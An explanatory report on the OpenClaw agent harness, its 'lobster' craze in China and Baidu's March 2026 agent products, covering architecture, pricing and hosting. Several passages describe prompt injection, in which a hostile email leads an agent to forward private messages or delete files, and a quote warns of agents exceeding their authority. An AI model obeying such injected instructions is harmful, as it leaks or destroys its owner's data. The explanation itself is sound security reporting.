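# Baidu's OpenClaw "lobster" agents, launched in March 2026

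## How OpenClaw works and why it spread in China

OpenClaw is a free, open-source program that lets an AI language model carry out tasks on a computer. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it in November 2025. By March 2026 it had set off a craze in China, where people call an agent built on it a "lobster" after OpenClaw's red logo. On 17 March 2026, Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, presented its own lobster agents for the cloud, phones, desktop computers and home speakers. The way OpenClaw works and the difficulty of installing it largely explain what those products do and why there was a market for them.

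### Chatbots, agents and harnesses

OpenClaw is an AI agent, a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out in several steps by using software tools. An agent can email a letter to a landlord, for example, whereas a chatbot can only draft the letter for the user to send. OpenClaw's tools give it extensive access to the computer it runs on. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists a web browser, the command line, the files on the disk and numerous outside online services.

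OpenClaw is a harness, the software around a language model that gives it tools, memory and permissions. It has no model of its own, so the user has to choose one from an AI company. Gordon (2026) explains in *‘Raise a lobster’* that the harness supplies instructions for breaking a goal into subtasks, connections to other software, and a memory of what the agent has done. Because the model is separate, a user can swap an American model for a Chinese one and keep everything else.

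### One request from start to finish

A user might open Feishu, a workplace chat app from ByteDance, the company that created TikTok, and ask the agent to find yesterday's electricity bill in their email and put the due date in their calendar.

The message first reaches the Gateway, a single program that runs continuously on the user's own computer or a rented server. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, the Gateway maintains all of the agent's chat connections, and each machine runs only one Gateway. Ying and colleagues count more than twenty chat channels that OpenClaw can use, including Feishu. Phones and other computers can connect to the Gateway as "nodes" and give the agent access to their camera, screen recordings or location, once the owner approves them. The Gateway can also start work on a schedule, so an agent can check a mailbox every morning without being asked.

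Next, the Gateway assigns the message to a session, the stored record of one conversation. By default, according to OpenClaw's *Session Management*, all direct messages to an agent share one main session, so a conversation can begin in one app and continue in another. Each group chat has its own session. Someone who lets several people message the same agent directly has to change this setting to keep their conversations separate.

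OpenClaw then assembles the model's input from the program's basic instructions, the available skills (described below), a few standing files and the conversation so far. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the standing files include SOUL.md for the agent's identity and USER.md for facts about the owner.

The model outputs either an answer for the user or a tool call, which is a short structured request to run a particular tool with particular inputs. Here the first call would be a search of the mailbox. The model cannot open a mailbox itself, so the harness runs the search and passes the text of the email back to the model. The model then makes a second call, to the calendar. Once the entry is in, the model writes a sentence to confirm it, and because that output contains no tool call, the loop ends. OpenClaw sends the sentence back to Feishu and saves the exchange to the session's file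 on disk, so that the user's next message can refer to "that bill".

OpenClaw's *Agent loop* describes the same cycle and adds two rules that matter for longer jobs. OpenClaw handles one run at a time within a session, which stops two tasks from scrambling the same history. It also ends a run after 48 hours unless the owner sets another limit, so the design allows for tasks that take much longer than handling a bill.

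The model receives both the owner's request and the contents of an email as text, so it can follow instructions in a hostile email as if the owner had given them. This attack is called prompt injection. In a January post on the OpenClaw blog, Steinberger called it an unsolved problem across the industry.

### Tokens, skills and memory

Each pass through the model costs money. AI companies charge by the token, roughly a short word or part of one, for both what the model reads and what it writes. A chatbot's answer usually takes one pass. The electricity bill task takes at least three (search, calendar, confirmation), and each pass includes the instructions, the skills and the growing conversation. This is why a free program can be expensive to run. Reuters' *OpenClaw Craze Turns Ordinary Chinese into 'Lobster' Farmers* (2026) described people from students to retirees spending large sums on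 tokens.

A tool performs an action, while a skill gives the model instructions for doing one kind of job with the tools it has. Each skill is a folder containing a text file called SKILL.md, which holds a description and the instructions. Some skills also include scripts or settings. A skill for handling invoices might list which details to look for and where to enter them. Writing a skill takes little or no programming, which partly explains why there are so many.

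Users share skills through ClawHub, a free public store. According to OpenClaw's *ClawHub*, one command installs a skill, and the agent loads it in its next session. Almost anyone may publish there, and the main condition is having an account at least a week old on GitHub, the site where programmers keep and share code. ClawHub also keeps old versions of each skill, so users can see what its publisher has changed.

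A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, OpenClaw replaces the older part with a summary. Anything the agent needs to keep must be saved in ordinary text files. OpenClaw's *Memory*, in a version from March 2026, describes two kinds: a daily log, of which the agent reads today's and yesterday's pages when a session starts, and an optional file called MEMORY.md for things worth keeping longer. Before summarising a session, OpenClaw prompts the model to write down anything important, because the model has no other record of what happened last week. The files grow as the agent works, and its owner can open, correct or delete them. Much of what Chinese users call training a lobster is probably this gradual build-up of notes and skills, which leaves the model itself unchanged.

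### From Warelay to OpenClaw

The program began as a way to reach an AI model from WhatsApp. Steinberger calls it a weekend project and says it was first called "WhatsApp Relay", or Warelay for short. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) dates the first change in its public code to 25 November 2025.

It soon became Clawd, or Clawdbot, a pun on Claude, the model made by the American company Anthropic. Anthropic's lawyers asked for a different name. On 27 January 2026 the project became Moltbot, because lobsters molt. On 30 January it became OpenClaw, because Steinberger thought Moltbot "never quite rolled off the tongue". The project kept its lobster mascot through both changes.

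GitHub users can mark a project with a star, much like a bookmark, so stars give a rough measure of attention. OpenClaw had more than 100,000 when Steinberger announced the final name at the end of January. Willison recorded 196,000 on 15 February, along with 10,000 code changes from 600 contributors, and GitHub showed 247,000 on 2 March. Few projects have collected stars so fast, although stars are a poor measure of use because a person can give one without installing the program.

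On 14 February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He wrote on his personal site, steipete, that OpenClaw could have become a huge company, but that this did not excite him because he had already spent 13 years building one. The program would move to a foundation and stay open. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed the next day that OpenAI would keep supporting it. The licence mattered more to companies in China than Steinberger's new employer did, because it allows anyone to copy the code, change it and sell the result without asking permission.

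### Why ordinary users needed help

Steinberger also wrote in his farewell post that his goal in the new job was to build an agent that "even my mum can use". In early 2026, OpenClaw was not yet that simple. freeCodeCamp's tutorial *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* lists prerequisites, most of which would be new to someone who had only used a chatbot.

The first difficulty in setting up OpenClaw is the terminal, a window in which the user types commands instead of clicking. The user has to install Node.js, a program that runs the kind of code OpenClaw is written in, and then edit configuration files by hand, where a missing comma can stop OpenClaw from working. The user also needs an access key for a model, which is a long password from an AI company that links each request to an account, usually a paid one. Anyone who has the key can spend the owner's money. Finally,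 the machine has to stay on. If a laptop goes to sleep, the Gateway stops and messages to the agent get no reply. freeCodeCamp suggests using an old desktop computer or a small rented server, which a beginner would also have to set up and secure.

Early OpenClaw deliberately let users choose the model, the chat apps, the skills and how the program ran. Hobbyists liked this, but newcomers had to understand a setting for each choice, as the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 pointed out in *OpenClaw史上最大更新来了，快凉的龙虾拿到了大结果* (2026), an article on version 2.0. That version simplified installation at the end of August. In March, people who wanted a lobster still had to find someone to set it up.

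### Raising lobsters

The Chinese phrase for running an OpenClaw agent is *yǎng lóngxiā*, "raising a lobster", which Fang, in *China's OpenClaw craze*, treats as a cultural phenomenon in its own right. People also use the verb for keeping a pet or bringing up a child, and it suits a program that has to be fed tokens and gets more useful as its owner teaches it. Reuters spoke to Fan Xinquan, a 60-year-old retired electronics worker in Beijing who had started raising one. Fan hoped it would organise a career's worth of specialist knowledge better than chatbots such as DeepSeek could.

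On Friday 6 March, nearly 1,000 people lined up with their laptops outside the Shenzhen headquarters of Tencent, the company that owns the WeChat messaging app. Engineers from its cloud division installed OpenClaw for them for free, and Gordon mentions students, retirees and office workers in the line. A news photograph dated 11 March shows people queuing for the same service at Baidu's Beijing headquarters. Footage of the crowds outside both companies then filled news sites and social media, according to Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026). The events were promotions, and pictures of queues are good publicity, so the turnout is a poor guide to how many people kept using the program.

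People also paid to have OpenClaw installed, which is better evidence of demand. Cheng (2026), in *'AI lobster' propels launch of localized Chinese products*, found installers on Chinese shopping sites who charged 50 to 300 yuan ($7 to $40) to do the job remotely and about 500 yuan to come in person. One Beijing programmer who started installing OpenClaw on the side had more than 100 employees and 7,000 orders within weeks, the Council on Foreign Relations reported in *China’s Platform Economy Is an AI Deployment Engine*. The same article says that computer sales on Tmall, a large shopping site, rose 40 percent in March as people bought separate machines for their agents. Some customers soon changed their minds, and Cao and Jiang, in *China’s OpenClaw users paid to install viral AI agent*, describe a market for paid removal as well.

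Local governments also offered funding. Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, offered grants of up to 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) for "one-person companies", firms whose founder is the sole shareholder, in the hope that agents would do the work of staff. Wuxi, a city near Shanghai, offered up to 5 million yuan for advances in robotics and industry that used OpenClaw. Other cities gave away computing time or paid cash rewards. The Council on Foreign Relations connects this to the national "AI+" policy, which urges every sector to adopt AI and leaves local officials competing to show results. The central authorities were more cautious. By 11 March, the day of the queue at Baidu, they had warned government agencies and state-owned companies against installing OpenClaw on work devices.

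The security company SecurityScorecard counted 85,000 active copies of OpenClaw in China in mid-March and 48,900 in the United States, figures cited by the Council on Foreign Relations. Both are probably too low. Such companies usually count by scanning the internet, and OpenClaw's Gateway by default accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, so a scan would miss most copies on home laptops. The comparison between the two countries is also unreliable if more Chinese users rented servers, which are easier to find. Still, counting methods alone probably don't explain a gap that large. By September the United States had more copies than China, according to *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (Capelouto, 2026).

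OpenClaw spread in China for several reasons. It worked with Chinese models early on. The January release that brought the final name also added Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing startup Moonshot, and a model from the phone maker Xiaomi. Jan Wuppermann of the technology firm NTT Data told Gordon about a general readiness to try anything new, and cited a remark from Chinese friends, "It's there anyway, I may as well use it." Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, argued in Cheng's article that OpenClaw had broken a few giants' hold on advanced AI and made it affordable for small firms and individuals. His argument holds for the program itself, but less so for the tokens it uses.

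The tokens also help explain why large companies sent engineers out to install somebody else's free software. An agent can work through the night, so it can use many more tokens than a person asking a chatbot a few questions. It also needs a model and often a server, and China's cloud companies sell both. Within weeks, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, JD.com and Baidu had all adopted OpenClaw or a variant of it. Investors saw the same opportunity but at first favored younger companies. Shares in MiniMax, a Chinese AI startup with its own OpenClaw product, rose so far that in early March the company was briefly worth more than Baidu, although Baidu's 2025 revenue was more than 230 times as large.

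## What Baidu announced on 17 March 2026

Baidu presented its lobster agents in Beijing on the afternoon of Tuesday 17 March, at an AI Day session devoted to OpenClaw. Shen Dou, an executive vice-president who heads the company's cloud business, explained why Baidu was backing OpenClaw, a free program it had not written. Six days earlier, people had queued at Baidu's headquarters for installations. Baidu now also had lobsters for phones and living rooms.

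### The five lobsters

张琪玮, who reported on the event for the trade paper China Electronics News (2026), calls the range a *quánjiātǒng* ("family bucket"), a fast-food term that Chinese companies also use for a set of related products. Each product's nickname is based on the Chinese word for lobster, usually shortened to *xiā* ("shrimp").

| Chinese label | Product | What it is | Status on 17 March |
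|---|---|---|---|
| 云端虾, "cloud lobster" | DuClaw | OpenClaw on Baidu's servers, which people use through a web page | Out since 11 March |
| 手机虾, "phone lobster" | RedClaw | An agent that operates phone apps | Out since 12 March under another name |
| 安全虾, "security lobster" | Baidu's security product | Protection for people and companies that run lobsters | Part of the range that day |
| 桌面虾, "desktop lobster" | DuMate | An agent for office work on a computer | New |
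| 家用小龙虾, "household lobster" | Xiaodu lobster | OpenClaw through Baidu's smart speakers | New |

Baidu had been adding OpenClaw to its products for a month. On 14 February, its main app began letting users start the program with one click, according to CnTechPost's *Baidu releases DuClaw as its 'OpenClaw', joining fierce Chinese AI race*. DuClaw followed on 11 March, the day of the queue. DoNews' *百度智能云*, a running list of headlines about Baidu's cloud business, dates the phone app to 12 March. The app was then called Red Finger Operator, and Baidu renamed it on the day of the event, according to Deep News' *Deconstructing Baidu's Isolation Approach in "Shrimp Farming"*.

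That left DuMate and the Xiaodu lobster as the new products, and the public probably could not use either that afternoon. DoNews dates DuMate's launch to 22 March. Reuters reported that Xiaodu's speakers "will integrate" OpenClaw, but 青山 (2026), in *家用小龙虾” 上线*, described the household lobster as already launched.

Reuters gave four examples of what the agents could do: edit videos, create presentations, conduct research and order coffee. The Xiaodu lobster could order coffee, and RedClaw could also order meals. Research best fits DuClaw, which came with skills for searching the web, Baidu's encyclopedia and its index of academic papers. Presentations are office work, so DuMate probably handled them. It is less clear which product edited videos. DuMate is the most likely because it works with files in bulk, but 张琪玮 describes it as converting files, analysing data and working across several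 applications, and doesn't mention video.

The press reports describe a demonstration of only one of these tasks and give only Baidu's description of the other three. In the demonstration, a Baidu employee asked a Xiaodu speaker to have the lobster order a McDonald's coffee, and 青山 writes that the agent opened the necessary app and placed the order. One successful order by Baidu's staff is weak evidence of how well the product would work in customers' homes. Baidu also released several new skills, including one for building apps and a set for marketing.

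### Shen Dou's predictions

According to 张琪玮's summary, Shen drew three predictions from OpenClaw's sudden success. He expected that skills would break traditional software into smaller pieces, that records of OpenClaw use would improve the models behind it, and that agents would connect previously separate products.

The prediction about software starts from the fact that most programs bundle hundreds of functions, while most users need only a few. Someone might open an accounting package just to turn a pile of invoices into a spreadsheet. An agent could do that with a single skill, and the user might never see the package. If enough people worked this way, companies would sell separate functions to agents instead of whole programs to people.

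This assumes that a function can work outside the program that contains it. A skill is mostly a set of instructions, so it often needs a complete service behind it, as Baidu's own search skill does. Shen said that users had downloaded it more than 45,000 times and that search skills would become basic infrastructure for agents. But the skill is useful only because Baidu runs a search engine. It changes how people reach the search engine without splitting the engine into separate parts.

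Business software may be even harder to break up. Software companies' shares fell after the release of an AI coding tool. On 11 March Chen Xudong, who chairs IBM Greater China, responded that investors underestimated how complex business applications are, and that modernising them also means changing a company's data, infrastructure and ways of working. IBM earns money from that complexity, so Chen had a reason to stress it. But a payroll system has to enforce tax rules, keep records for auditors and control who can see a salary, and a folder of instructions does none of that by itself.

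Shen's prediction about models describes a loop in which people give agents tasks, the records of those tasks help developers train better models, and better models attract more people. The records are valuable because they can show a whole job, including the request, each tool the agent used, the errors and the user's corrections. A chatbot conversation usually shows only what the model wrote and whether the user asked again.

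Baidu benefits only if it can obtain the records and use them to improve its own models, and neither is certain. When people run OpenClaw on their own computers, the session files stay there, and the text goes to whichever model company they have chosen. Baidu is better placed to obtain records from DuClaw because it runs the service. However, CnTechPost lists DeepSeek, Kimi-K2.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax-M2.5 as the models DuClaw supported at launch, and all four come from other companies. Baidu could still train its own Ernie models on such records if its users agreed. Business customers would be the least likely to agree, and Baidu advertised DuMate to them partly by promising that they could control where their data went.

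The loop also favours whoever has the most users, because a company that starts with a small share collects fewer records and its models improve more slowly. Shen's argument therefore gives Baidu a good reason to move quickly, but it is only weak evidence that Baidu would win.

In his boldest prediction, Shen told the audience that the technology could become "an operating-system-level capability for a new era" and unlock almost all hardware. An operating system such as Windows or Android controls what programs can do with the screen, the files and the network. An agent at that level would do something similar across a household's devices. A person could state a goal once, and the agent would choose which apps and devices to use.

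Huang Rongsheng, the chief architect at Xiaodu, made a similar comparison at the event. GMT8 Press' *The top executives of Baidu are also keeping an eye on OpenClaw* (2026) reports that he considered it no exaggeration to liken OpenClaw to Linux, the free operating system that runs most of the world's servers, and expected the trend to last ten years or more. Linux spread widely partly because anyone could use it, and no single company collects the profits. Similarly, OpenClaw could become just as common without giving Baidu any advantage over the other companies that offer it.

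The Council on Foreign Relations points out that agents also depend on apps for payment, messaging and shopping, and that Tencent and Alibaba can supply all of these themselves. Baidu's agents would need permission to use competitors' apps for many everyday errands. Chinese regulators could make this easier by opening up those apps. In 2021 the industry ministry campaigned against the "walled gardens" of Tencent and Alibaba, and regulators have also made rival companies' smart-home devices work together.

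Phone makers can build agents directly into their phones. In early March, Xiaomi announced its own lobster, which is built into the phone's operating system, China Electronics News reports. Baidu has no phone of its own, so RedClaw operates apps on a virtual phone in Baidu's cloud. Deep News notes that such an agent can do only what the cloud platform supports, which may be much less than the owner's real phone can do.

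Shen also expected agents to get cheaper. The next day his own division announced that it would raise AI computing prices by 5 to 30 percent from 18 April because of growing demand and higher costs. Prices might still fall later, and agents might eventually need fewer tokens per job, but in the short run the popularity of lobsters probably helped push costs up.

"This lobster is still not perfect," Shen said, adding that it "makes mistakes, takes detours and sometimes even complicates simple things." These flaws matter most if an agent is to serve as an operating system, which people expect to work almost every time. Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time and never corrects itself, it will finish a ten-step task without a mistake only about 60 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, the figure is about 90 percent. Agents can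 detect and fix some of their errors, so real results may be better, but each fix uses more tokens.

His remark about complicating simple things applies especially to the household lobster. Ordering a coffee takes a few taps on a phone, so an agent that has to ask which size, which branch and which account to charge may save its owner no time.

### Why Baidu wanted a new contest

Baidu's founder and chief executive, Robin Li, introduced the chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023, only a few months after ChatGPT's release and three years and a day before the lobster event. Li showed journalists pre-recorded demonstrations, and Baidu's share price dropped before the presentation ended, according to Reuters' *China's Baidu reveals more capabilities of AI-powered chatbot Ernie*. The shares recovered the next day. For a while, Ernie Bot was China's closest equivalent to ChatGPT.

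Baidu did not keep its lead. In February 2025 it promised to make Ernie Bot free from 1 April, which *Baidu shares pop after it makes ERNIE Bot, its flagship AI product* (Lim, 2025) describes as a bid to catch up with competitors. In March 2025 it released two new models, Ernie 4.5 and X1, after the startup DeepSeek had shaken the industry with cheap models that it said matched the best American ones. Reuters' *China's Baidu launches two new AI models as industry competition heats up* describes the release as an effort to stand out in a crowded field. A year later Baidu was still trying to regain ground, while ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao and Alibaba's Qwen had surged in popularity.

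It is hard to win people back from one free chatbot to another that does much the same thing. Agents gave Baidu a chance to compete in a new product category before most people had chosen a product, and gave it more to sell. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that an agent can use five to thirty times as many tokens on a task as a chat conversation does, and Baidu's cloud division can earn money from an agent even when the customer prefers another company's model.

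Song Lu, a deputy general manager in the cloud division, said at the event that OpenClaw had overturned some of Baidu's earlier ideas about agents and that the company's most senior executives were following the project. TechNode (2026) reported that by May, Li was telling developers that competition in AI was moving from models to agents. This view suited Baidu, whose chatbot had fallen behind, but its competitors were acting on it too.

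Zac Cheah, co-founder of the Singapore platform Pundi AI, told Reuters that tools like OpenClaw were spreading quickly in China partly because Doubao, Yuanbao and Qwen had already made AI familiar to the public. The owners of those chatbots also had an advantage in reaching users, because they could offer agents to people who already used their products every day.

### Rival launches in the same month

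Baidu's event came at the end of two crowded weeks. CnTechPost and China Electronics News describe six competing products from four companies.

| Company | Product | Date in March 2026 | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | QoderWork | 3 March | Desktop agent for office workers |
| ByteDance | ArkClaw | 9 March | OpenClaw hosted in the cloud |
| Tencent | WorkBuddy | By 11 March | Workplace agent that needs no setup |
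| Tencent | QClaw | In testing by 11 March | Agent on the user's computer, controlled through WeChat |
| Zhipu | AutoClaw | 10 March | OpenClaw on the user's computer, with more than 50 skills included |
| Alibaba | Wukong | 17 March | Workplace platform for companies, by invitation |

DuClaw differed little from its competitors. ByteDance had released a hosted version of OpenClaw two days before DuClaw, and several other companies also promised that users would not have to install the software. DuMate also had existing competitors, including QoderWork and AutoClaw. The speaker was more distinctive, since none of the six products in the table is a household device.

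Alibaba presented its Wukong agent on the same day as Baidu's event and planned to build it into DingTalk, its workplace app, which more than 20 million organisations use. DingTalk's founder, Chen Hang, warned that companies that installed lobsters carelessly risked data leaks, malicious skills and agents that exceeded their authority. Chen said that DingTalk had begun work on a similar product in 2025 but had held it back until then for safety reasons.

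Chen described Wukong as DingTalk broken into pieces and rebuilt with AI, and Alibaba planned a marketplace where companies could get skills for it. Skills from Alibaba's shopping sites and its payment service, Alipay, were to follow. This plan would split software into smaller parts, as Shen predicted skills would do, but Alibaba would own the place where customers find them. Tencent had a similar advantage with QClaw, because users could send the agent orders from WeChat. Baidu offered lobsters for more kinds of device than either company, but it had no workplace or messaging app of comparable reach to offer them through.

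## DuClaw, the agent hosted in Baidu's cloud

Baidu released DuClaw, its hosted version of OpenClaw, on 11 March 2026 and advertised it as "zero deployment". Deployment is the work of getting a program ready to take requests. According to TechNode's *Baidu launches zero deployment OpenClaw service DuClaw* (2026), customers did not have to set up a server, choose an image (a ready-made disk copy containing an operating system and programs) or configure a model key.

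### Three ways to run a lobster

People who wanted a lobster could install OpenClaw on their own computer, rent a server with it preinstalled, or use a hosted service such as DuClaw. These options differ mainly in where the Gateway runs. Tsinghua University Press's introduction to OpenClaw lists storing data and checking permissions among the Gateway's functions, so whoever runs the Gateway also controls both.

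Baidu published a guide for people who want to install OpenClaw on their own computers, since it can sell them model access. The user first installs Node.js version 22 or later and runs a command that downloads OpenClaw. Next they create a settings file in their home folder and paste in 47 lines of text, replacing a placeholder with their key from Qianfan, Baidu's platform for AI models. A final command sets up OpenClaw to run in the background.

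Renting a server removes most of the installation. Alibaba Cloud's *Integrate OpenClaw with WeChat* describes how a customer buys a small server with OpenClaw on it, by default in Beijing and for 12 months. The customer then clicks "Initialize" on the server's page in Alibaba's control panel, chooses a model supplier from a list and links the agent to WeChat. These steps apply to OpenClaw versions from May onwards, so people who rented a server in March may have had more to do. Alibaba also rents out cloud desktops, and according to its *OpenClaw FAQ*, a customer who already has one can add OpenClaw by switching to a different image. Either way, the customer still has to look after the machine, install updates and decide who may connect to it.

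With DuClaw, the customer opens a web page, chooses a model and types a request. Baidu does the rest.

| | Own computer | Rented server | DuClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the server | The user | The cloud company provides the machine and the customer manages it | Baidu |
| Who supplies the model key | The user | The customer, from a model supplier | Baidu |
| Where the files are | On the user's disk | On a rented disk in a data centre | In Baidu's cloud |

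Hosting can also protect customers from bad updates. On 24 March, a major OpenClaw update rebuilt the system for plugins, which extend the program. According to DoNews, the update disabled many of them, including one that connected OpenClaw to WeChat. People who had installed OpenClaw themselves had to wait for a fix or go back to an older version. A hosting company can test an update first and delay it for everyone, but its mistakes can also affect every customer at once.

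### Models, skills and missing chat apps

At launch, customers could switch between DuClaw's models without opening an account with each model's developer. DuClaw came with skills for Baidu Search, Baidu Baike (the encyclopedia) and Baidu Scholar already installed.

DuClaw did not yet work with chat apps, but The Standard's *Baidu launches zero deployment OpenClaw service DuClaw* reported that Baidu planned to add WeCom, DingTalk and Feishu. These workplace apps belong to Baidu's rivals Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, respectively. Adding them was probably not technically difficult, at least for Feishu, which OpenClaw already supported.

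DuClaw was less useful for scheduled jobs because it lacked links to chat apps. Xinmin Weekly (2026) described a manager whose agent starts work at eight every morning. It summarises the news, lists the day's appointments, drafts replies to emails and sends the result to the manager's phone. A cloud agent suits this job because its server is always on, but without a chat app the manager would have to remember to open DuClaw's web page to read the report.

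There is no good evidence that Baidu delivered any of the three links. DoNews's running list of news about Baidu's cloud business mentions DuClaw only at its launch. But that list has only a handful of items from 2026, and Baidu could have added a chat app without press coverage.

### What a task costs

In March, Baidu sold DuClaw together with its Qianfan Coding Plan, a subscription that covers the use of AI models. According to CnTechPost, the bundle cost 17.8 yuan ($2.59) for the first month, compared with a regular price of 142 yuan (about $21) a month.

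On its own, the Coding Plan came in two sizes. The Chinese buyer's guide *百度智能云千帆Coding Plan购买教程及优惠方案* lists these prices and limits, and warns that Baidu gives no refunds:

| Plan | Monthly price | Requests per 5 hours | Requests per week | Requests per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 40 yuan | 1,200 | 9,000 | 18,000 |
| Pro | 200 yuan | 6,000 | 45,000 | 90,000 |

The DuClaw bundle probably included Lite, since Pro alone cost more than 142 yuan. All three limits apply at once. According to the price-comparison site token-plan.pages.dev, a customer who reaches any of them has to upgrade to Pro or wait for that limit to reset.

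A request here is one pass through the model. Alibaba Cloud's *Coding Plan overview* (2026) puts a simple task at about 5 to 10 requests. At that rate, Lite would cover 1,800 to 3,600 simple tasks a month, or at least 60 a day, which is more than most people would give an agent by hand.

The cost of a task depends on how many tokens the model reads and writes. Suppose, for illustration, that finding an electricity bill and adding its due date to a calendar takes eight requests. The first contains 20,000 tokens of instructions, skills and conversation. Each later request repeats everything before it and adds 1,000 new tokens, such as the text of an email. The model writes 300 tokens per request. In total, it reads 188,000 tokens, of which only 27,000 are new.

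Model companies often charge less for repeated text because they can store some of the work of processing it, which is known as caching. jia.je's *coding plan*, a list of AI prices, gives rates for Kimi K2.7-Code, a newer model than the Kimi that DuClaw offered at launch. At those rates, the task would cost:

| | Tokens | Price per million tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text the model reads | 27,000 | 6.5 yuan | 0.18 yuan |
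| Repeated text the model reads | 161,000 | 1.3 yuan | 0.21 yuan |
| Text the model writes | 2,400 | 27 yuan | 0.06 yuan |
| Total | 190,400 | | 0.45 yuan |

That is about 7 US cents. Without the caching discount, the same task would cost 1.29 yuan, nearly three times as much. The text the model writes is only a small part of the bill in either case.

If each task costs 0.45 yuan, a customer who paid 17.8 yuan for the first month would use up the fee after about 40 tasks. At the regular price of 142 yuan, it would take about 315 tasks, or roughly ten a day. Baidu's own costs are probably lower than these retail prices, because it can run copies of openly available models on its own machines. Still, a flat fee makes money only if most customers use much less than they could.

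An agent that sent a request every 15 seconds, day and night, would use about 9,700 yuan worth of tokens in 30 days at the rates in the example. That pace would just stay within Lite's five-hour limit, but the agent would reach the weekly limit after about 37 hours. The monthly limit of 18,000 requests caps one customer's use at about 1,000 yuan worth of tokens. This is still seven times the regular price of the bundle, so Baidu could lose money on heavy users, but the cap limits how much.

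The cap is also imprecise because it counts requests and ignores their length. The settings in Baidu's installation guide let the model handle up to 98,304 tokens at once, almost five times the size of the first request in the example. A request that long uses no more of the allowance than a very short one. In Leiphone's June interview *一线对谈丨「龙虾」过后，百度不想再卷Token了*, Xin Zhou, who runs the AI and model platform at Baidu's cloud division, said the industry had moved from counting calls to counting tokens because calls varied so much in size.

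Other companies also found flat fees hard to sustain. DoNews reported that Anthropic's Claude subscriptions stopped covering use through OpenClaw on 4 April because Anthropic had not designed them for it. Alibaba stopped selling its own Lite plan to new customers on 20 March, and existing customers could no longer renew it from 13 April, according to a later version of Alibaba Cloud's *Coding plan overview*. Tencent released ClawPro, a hosted lobster for companies, on 2 April. It had flexible pricing and let customers control how many tokens their agents used.

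Baidu seems to have kept its Lite plan for longer. The site token-plan.pages.dev still listed it at 40 yuan, with the same limits, after DeepSeek released its V4 model. By then the plan also included Baidu's own Ernie 4.5 Turbo. Tokens were still scarce in June, when Xin said large buyers sometimes could not get them even at full price.

### Keeping the agent off the user's computer

The strongest safety argument for DuClaw is that it runs on a machine with none of the user's private files. An agent on a laptop may be able to read family photos, tax records and saved passwords. If it misunderstands an instruction or follows a prompt injection, it could delete them or send them to a stranger. The same mistake in DuClaw could affect only what the user has uploaded or connected.

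This also makes DuClaw worse at some jobs. Xinmin Weekly gives the example of asking OpenClaw to sort the PDF files on a desktop into folders by date. A local agent can read the file names and move the files. With a hosted agent, the user would have to upload the files and then download the result. ByteDance's hosted lobster, ArkClaw, works this way. The user guide from Volcengine, ByteDance's cloud business, has a section on uploading files and managing them in a cloud workspace.

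Keeping the agent off the user's laptop does not protect their online accounts. An agent needs access to an email account and a calendar to deal with the electricity bill, wherever it runs. A hostile email could therefore trick DuClaw into forwarding private messages, just as it could trick a local agent. The user also has to trust Baidu with that access, the uploaded files, the conversations and the agent's notes. A break-in at Baidu could expose many customers' data at once, although Baidu's engineers are probably better at protecting a server than a beginner who has just installed OpenClaw.

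The owner of a local installation can edit the agent's memory files and copy them to another computer. A DuClaw customer can do this only as far as Baidu allows, and could lose them if Baidu closed the service.

Local agents are less private than they may seem. OpenClaw later added a private mode that keeps a conversation out of the files on the disk, but the model supplier still receives the messages, as Wallstreetcn's *刚刚，OpenClaw 2.0来了，龙虾升级* explains. Someone who follows Baidu's installation guide still sends their requests to Baidu, because the settings file connects OpenClaw to Qianfan. Compared with a DuClaw user, that person mainly keeps control of the stored files and account logins. To keep the text at home as well, they would have to run a model on their own computer, which takes a powerful machine and usually means using a weaker model.

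DuClaw therefore made most sense for tasks that used public information, such as comparing products or collecting news, because its search skills were useful and it needed no private accounts. For work with confidential documents, the choice depended on whether the user trusted Baidu more than their own ability to secure a computer.

### DuClaw after March

It is unclear whether Baidu still sold DuClaw in late 2026. It does not appear to have announced a closure, but after March its attention moved to DuMate, its desktop agent, known in Chinese as Dazi. In the June interview, Xin gave DuMate as Baidu's example of a general-purpose agent. In August, Baidu began moving the staff and resources behind dodo, an agent for its own employees, into the DuMate team, according to TechNode's *Baidu Reportedly Folds Internal Agent dodo into Baidu Dazi* (2026).

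Baidu also reorganised its cloud division that month. TechNode's *Baidu Cloud reportedly separates its AI agent and MaaS businesses* (2026) describes a new division for agents, with Qianfan and sales of model access moved to an infrastructure division. DuClaw, an agent sold with a Qianfan subscription, had combined the two businesses. The change would have made the bundle harder to manage, but it is not evidence that Baidu stopped selling it.

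DuClaw's main advantage also shrank at the end of August, when OpenClaw 2.0 simplified installation. According to Wallstreetcn, the new installer looks for AI accounts and models already on the computer, lets the user choose one and checks that it responds before saving the settings. Beginners therefore had less reason to pay 142 yuan a month to avoid the setup, though a hosted agent was still more convenient for overnight jobs because users didn't have to leave their computers on. Baidu may have kept DuClaw running for existing customers while it promoted Dazi to new ones.

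## RedClaw on the phone and the Xiaodu lobster at home

Two of Baidu's lobsters, RedClaw and the Xiaodu lobster, were for everyday errands away from a computer. Both can place orders, so mistakes can cost their owners money, and it matters who gives the instructions and who checks them.

### From Red Finger Operator to RedClaw

RedClaw was previously called Red Finger Operator (红手指Operator), after Red Finger, a "cloud phone" service. A cloud phone is an Android phone that exists only as software on a server, and the customer sees and controls it through an app. 3DM's *红手指云手机ios下载官网* (2026), a download page for the service, compares it to owning a second phone and suggests using it to leave a game running all day or log in to several accounts at once.

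Song's *Baidu launches ‘cloud phone’ to offer remote computing to consumers* describes an earlier version of this kind of product, which let Android users play demanding games stored on Baidu's servers. In RedClaw, an agent operates the phone for the user.

Baidu promoted RedClaw as the world's first mobile lobster, according to Deep News. Xiaomi had announced its phone lobster earlier, so Baidu's claim is true only if it is limited to apps that anyone could download.

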